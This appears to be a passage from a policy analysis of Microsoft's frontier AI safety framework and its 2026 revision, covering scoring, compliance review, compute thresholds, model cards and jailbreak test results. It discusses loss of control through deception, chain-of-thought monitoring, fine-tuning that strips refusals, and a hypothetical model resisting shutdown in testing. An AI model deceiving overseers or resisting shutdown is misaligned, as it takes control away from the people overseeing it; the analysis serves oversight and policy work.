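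The 25% score for halting development is harder to accept. Stelling and colleagues call Microsoft's commitment to pause clear, but mark it down because the trigger is vague and Microsoft lays out no process. Yet they gave 50% to xAI, which promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", a promise they describe as heavily hedged. The criterion also covers withdrawing a model already in use, which may explain the difference, but many readers would still rank Microsoft's promise above xAI's.

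The assessors' treatment of risk modelling also shows how much the marks depended on judgement. They gave Microsoft 0% for publishing risk models because they saw no evidence that it had any, yet they wrote elsewhere that its capability thresholds "are grounded in risk modelling". A gap of two or three percentage points between companies therefore means little, but the difference between Microsoft's 18% and Anthropic's 34% is probably real.

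The study has a more serious limitation, which its authors acknowledge in general terms. They checked whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is well designed. Under evaluation frequency, they quote the footnote that exempts models no better than their rivals from the deeper capability assessment. They award 75% on that criterion, and their only stated criticism is that Microsoft does not tie the frequency of testing to computing power. The exemption is the framework's most serious flaw, but it seems not to have lowered this score.

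### Ratings of other promises

Microsoft has scored much higher in two assessments that did not cover this framework. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Microsoft 75% in a review of AI companies' safety policies, which drew on the company's own response about its practices. The centre called Microsoft's security controls excellent but thought the company could show more commitment to securing model weights. Microsoft also scored at least 60% in a ranking of how well companies had kept their pledges to the White House. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

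The ranking on the White House pledges measured what companies had done about those pledges, which are separate from the Seoul commitments. SaferAI measured how completely a document describes the management of severe risks. A company could do well on the first and poorly on the second, and neither result establishes whether it met the Seoul commitments.

### What a third-party compliance review would add

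A score based on a company's documents can be too low if its staff are more careful than the documents show, or too high if staff ignore what the documents say. Stelling and colleagues give an example of the second problem from xAI, which released Grok 4 without the usual published report on the model, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. Outsiders noticed because the report was supposed to be public, but they could not have noticed a skipped internal test.

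In a third-party compliance review, an outside body gets access to a company's records and checks whether staff did what the framework requires. G42 promises such a review every year. In the version of its policy that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised one roughly every year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Microsoft promises an internal audit but does not commit to an external one. It is unclear whether its internal auditors examine how well the safeguards work or only whether staff followed the required steps.

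At Microsoft, a reviewer could start with a list of every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs and check that staff had screened each one at the required stages and again within six months. The reviewer could also compare the ratings before and after mitigation with what the Executive Officers approved. A count of the models that skipped the deeper capability assessment because they showed no jump beyond the frontier would be especially useful. If no models had skipped it for that reason, the gap in the framework would matter much less in practice.

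Natasha Crampton's point that few companies are well established in testing AI is only a limited objection to a review of whether Microsoft followed its own rules. A reviewer needs to know a lot about biology to decide whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, but any competent auditor can establish whether a test took place in March. Microsoft could commission the procedural review first and add specialists for the harder questions. Outside testing of the models is also valuable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because of its varied work with external testers. But a test of one model does not show whether the company followed its rules for the others.

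The reviewer would also need the freedom to publish. All twelve companies scored 0% on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, so a critical report might never reach the public.

Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments does not require a review, so Microsoft does not breach them by going without one. California's frontier AI law gives companies a stronger reason to comply, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator would find it easier to prove that Microsoft missed a six-monthly test than that it wrongly judged an uplift to be less than meaningful.

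## The February 2026 revision and its use on Microsoft's own models

A year after the Paris summit, Microsoft revised its framework. It kept the basic procedure and the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, but changed what it watches for, how often it repeats its tests and which models it tests. Most of the changes follow new rules in Europe, California and New York. Microsoft has since released several models of its own, so its practice can be compared with the framework.

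### What Microsoft added

Microsoft now tracks two more capabilities. Loss of control means that a model can undermine human control, for example through deception, until people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down. Harmful manipulation is the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". SaferAI's assessors had criticised Microsoft for omitting both. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists both, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, as risks that developers of the largest models must assess.

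Neither capability has thresholds yet. Microsoft writes that it is still researching how to test for each risk and how much of it to accept. Staff must rate every tracked capability low or medium before release, but they have no definition of either rating for these two. Although the science is young, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists risk tiers for both. Listing tiers does not make the risks easy to measure, but it gives outsiders specific definitions to criticize.

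Other additions address complaints about the 2025 version more fully. Microsoft now describes how it models risk for each tracked capability. Staff work out who might misuse a model, in what scenario, and which technical bottlenecks they would face. If a weapon depends on a step that the model cannot help with, staff can rule out that scenario early and focus on others. Microsoft does not publish any of these scenarios. It also looks for new kinds of risk through open-ended red-teaming (attacking a model without a fixed list of dangers), literature reviews and incident monitoring.

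The passage on incidents is also much more detailed. Microsoft commits to investigating serious incidents, reporting them to regulators and affected customers as appropriate, and reviewing its response afterwards. It has also added a screening after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model into a useful assistant. This is an improvement because models now gain much of their skill at reasoning and coding at that stage.

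### What Microsoft loosened or removed

| Subject | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the deeper capability assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to a deployed model's risk profile |
| Reviewing the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publishing changes to the framework | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Material revisions within 30 days of adoption |
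| Models that Microsoft must screen | Those it expects to have frontier capabilities, or pre-trained with over 10^26 FLOPs | Those that frontier AI laws cover, and heavily fine-tuned models |
| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | A significant jump beyond the frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond it in most | No definition |
| Monitoring a model's chain of thought | "As appropriate" | No mention |

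The first change probably matters most in daily use. Microsoft still repeats the general screening every six months, but that screening does not test whether a model can help with a weapon. A deployed model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same, for instance when someone publishes a better way to connect it to hacking tools. Microsoft's new wording could cover such a change, but its examples all concern fine-tuning, and unlike the old rule, it relies on someone noticing the change before a test can be triggered.

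The effect of removing the definition of "frontier capabilities" is harder to judge. The old definition exempted models that only matched their rivals. Microsoft can now test such models, but it can also decide that they lack "frontier capabilities", since it still uses the phrase to determine which models go on to the deeper assessment.

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and developers can monitor this text for signs of a harmful plan. Microsoft had only promised to do so "as appropriate", so it formally gave up little. The timing is odd, however, because Microsoft has just begun to track deception and loss of control, which makes this monitoring more useful to it than before.

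### Which models the framework now covers

Microsoft now screens any model that falls under the frontier requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act, California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. The threshold in both state laws is 10^26 FLOPs, the same as Microsoft's old compute trigger. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs poses systemic risk, so the new scope includes some models trained with a tenth of the compute the old trigger required.

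But Microsoft has dropped its 2025 promise to screen any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, whatever its size. That promise would have become more useful as developers learned to build more capable models with less computing power. Legislators could also narrow the new scope by repealing these laws or raising the cut-offs, without any change to Microsoft's framework.

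Fine-tuned models have their own rule, which resembles guidance the European Commission issued in 2025. Microsoft screens a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the base model's compute, whether the base model is Microsoft's own or another developer's. For a base model that took 3×10^25 FLOPs, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOPs of fine-tuning.

Because developers often keep their compute figures secret, Microsoft uses a default of a third of 10^25 FLOPs, or about 3.3×10^24, for another developer's frontier model whose compute is unknown. If the base model took 10^26 FLOPs, a third of its actual compute would be ten times the default, so the default is cautious for the largest models.

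Even so, 3.3×10^24 FLOPs is an enormous amount of fine-tuning. Microsoft's division for building models, Microsoft AI, released a reasoning model called MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives 34.7 billion active parameters (the weights used for each piece of text) and 33.55 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, for the main training. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives:

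6 × (34.7 × 10^9) × (33.55 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOPs

Microsoft could therefore fine-tune an OpenAI model with almost half the compute it used for the main training of its own model, and the rule would not require a screening. Fine-tuning with far less compute can remove a model's refusal training, so compute is a poor measure of how dangerous fine-tuning is.

### Models that Microsoft hosts unchanged

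The largest gap is that the framework appears not to cover third-party models that Microsoft sells or builds into products without fine-tuning them. Microsoft's entries on loss of control and manipulation describe the framework as governing "first party frontier model development", and the company would hardly need a separate rule for fine-tuned third-party models if it already screened all the large ones. Read literally, however, "any model" that the laws cover could include OpenAI's.

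In July 2026 Microsoft introduced MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, its first in-house security model, which does roughly 95% of the work in MDASH, a system that searches software for vulnerabilities. MDASH sends the more demanding tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026). Microsoft's framework does not require a test of GPT-5.4 unless the company has fine-tuned it very heavily.

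The Seoul commitments cover systems as well as models, and a system can be more capable than any model inside it. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.4 is therefore not enough to determine how dangerous MDASH would be in the wrong hands. OpenAI does have its own safety framework, and Microsoft would gain little by repeating every one of its tests. Microsoft's general AI rules also apply to the product.

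### Did Microsoft explain its changes?

The Seoul commitments require companies to explain changes, and Microsoft's change log does this fairly well for the new tracked capabilities, the new scope and the fine-tuning rule. In it, Microsoft attributes the revision to the EU's Code of Practice and the two state laws.

Microsoft is less open about the safeguards it weakened. It writes that it is "adjusting the cadence" of the deeper capability assessment to match "emerging industry standards", but it names no standard and does not mention that the tests will become less regular. It cites "regulatory obligations" as the reason for reviewing the framework yearly. California's law requires a review at least once a year, so a review every six months would also have complied.

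Microsoft does not mention the lost definition or chain-of-thought monitoring in the change log, unless it counts them among "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency", though deleting the definition of a key term does not make a document clearer. It explained most of what it added but only part of what it removed. Outsiders can find the rest by comparing the two versions, but the duty to explain changes was meant to make that unnecessary.

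### What the law now enforces

As Stelling and colleagues note, new legislation increasingly includes companies' safety frameworks in its reporting requirements. California's SB 53 makes several of the Seoul commitments legal duties for large frontier model developers. They must publish a framework, comply with it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They have 30 days to publish any material change to the framework with a justification, the same as Microsoft's new deadline.

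The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Microsoft takes in that much revenue in less than two minutes, so the publicity from a lawsuit and the documents disclosed in court would probably hurt it more than the fine. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model much more, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

California's fine may not yet apply to Microsoft. SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOPs, including later fine-tuning. The main training of MAI-Thinking-1 took about a fourteenth of that. If Microsoft has no model above the threshold, it could violate its own framework without breaking this law. The Seoul commitments might still apply, but they carry no penalty.

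### What Microsoft published about MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft has promised to publish evaluations and a risk rating for any model that goes through the framework. Microsoft AI's long technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 describes extensive safety testing. In fifteen rounds, Microsoft AI's testers ran more than 2,170 scenarios in which they tried to talk the model into breaking a policy, usually over five to ten turns. Microsoft's separate AI Red Team and outside vendors then attacked the model further. They found, for example, that it would give answers in Yoruba or Burmese that it reliably refused to give in English, and the developers added training data to narrow the gap.

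Microsoft AI also tested about 9,500 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The most adaptive kind succeeded between 25% and 32% of the time against MAI-Thinking-1 and three models from OpenAI and Anthropic. By this measure, Microsoft's model was about as safe as its competitors, but none of the four could reliably resist a persistent attacker.

These tests measure how often the model refuses, but the framework's thresholds concern what it can do when it does not refuse. The report states that structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift "are out of scope for this release". Without them, Microsoft had little basis for rating how much the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and its account of the safety testing contains no such rating.

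This is not necessarily a breach, because the model may never have come under the framework. Its training compute of roughly 7×10^24 FLOPs is below the EU's threshold, although its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would add to the total. It also wasn't clearly ahead of its rivals, since human raters slightly preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 but preferred Claude Opus 4.6 to it. Microsoft could have cleared this up by stating whether it had screened the model and what it found.

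The shorter *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to the technical report for all evaluations. Under "acceptable use policy", it states that "the provider" (Microsoft) "has not supplied this information".

### The cyber and coding models

Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) comes much closer to what the framework calls for. The AI Red Team tested the model's ability to write malware, find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and develop working exploits. It ran automated attacks that drew on more than a million jailbreak conversations, and human experts tried the model in realistic security work. An independent third party, which the card does not name, then assessed the model and reported no critical findings. Microsoft also restricts the model to approved MDASH customers.

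Some of the results are public. The model scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which tests whether an AI agent can exploit real flaws in web applications, and zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, which tests whether it can write exploits. Microsoft ran these benchmarks on the release version, after safety training that taught the model to avoid offensive tasks, so a zero could mean either that the model was unable to write an exploit or that it declined to. The zeros therefore don't establish that the model alone would be of little use for an advanced attack. Because of this ambiguity, the framework calls for ratings both before and after mitigation, but the card includes neither.

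Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026), for a coding model released in August, contains less information. It lists three sets of security tests (CyberBench, CyberSecEval and SecRepo) but reports no scores for them and no risk rating. Microsoft offers this model to users of GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, so it reaches far more people than the cyber model does.

The new scope may not cover small specialised models. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash has only 5 billion active parameters, so a scope based on compute could easily miss it, though Microsoft tested it thoroughly. Its successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task, according to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). One benchmark does not establish that a model is dangerous, but Microsoft should publish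 a cyber rating for a model this capable and cheap, whatever its size.

### MAI-Base-2 and the autonomy threshold

Microsoft's next large model will be a better test of the framework. *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes the base model, MAI-Base-2. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reported that pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. MAI-Base-1, the base of MAI-Thinking-1, was pre-trained on about half as many.

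From those figures, the run comes to about 5.3×10^10 chip-seconds. It would pass 10^25 FLOPs if each chip averaged 190 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of the chip's top speed at the 16-bit precision common in training. To pass 10^26, each chip would have to average 1,900 trillion, which is unrealistic at 16 bits but possible with faster, less precise 8-bit arithmetic. MAI-Base-2 is therefore almost certainly above the EU's threshold and may be near California's.

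Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently* adds that the model has three trillion parameters and surpassed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a combined measure of reasoning. Microsoft should have screened a model of this size during pre-training and again afterwards. Whether it also needs the deeper capability assessment depends on "frontier capabilities", the term Microsoft no longer defines. A public rating may not be due yet, because the framework ties publication to deployment, and in mid-November Microsoft's website still offered MAI-Thinking-1 as its reasoning model.

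Autonomy may be the first threshold that such a model approaches, since the high rating starts at general tasks that take "multiple days" of human labour. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours. This means that the best of them succeed half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, or more than three working days.

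METR's result suggests that the best public models are at or near a threshold Microsoft set in early 2025, when the leading models managed tasks of about an hour. It does not prove that any model meets Microsoft's definition, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. The result also does not cover Microsoft's own models.

The same figures are evidence that a yearly review of the framework is too infrequent. METR found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. At that pace, the best models' time horizons could grow from under three hours to 27 hours between reviews.

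### The draft Code of Conduct

In September 2026 Microsoft opened a public consultation on a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

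The draft code is relevant to loss of control, the risk the framework covers least, because it describes how Microsoft wants its models to behave. Microsoft would also need a threshold for deciding what to do when a model falls short. If a model resisted shutdown in one test out of a thousand, it would have violated the code, but Microsoft would still need a rule for whether to release it. Microsoft could write that rule by turning the code's requirements into tests and setting a failure rate above which it would withhold the model.
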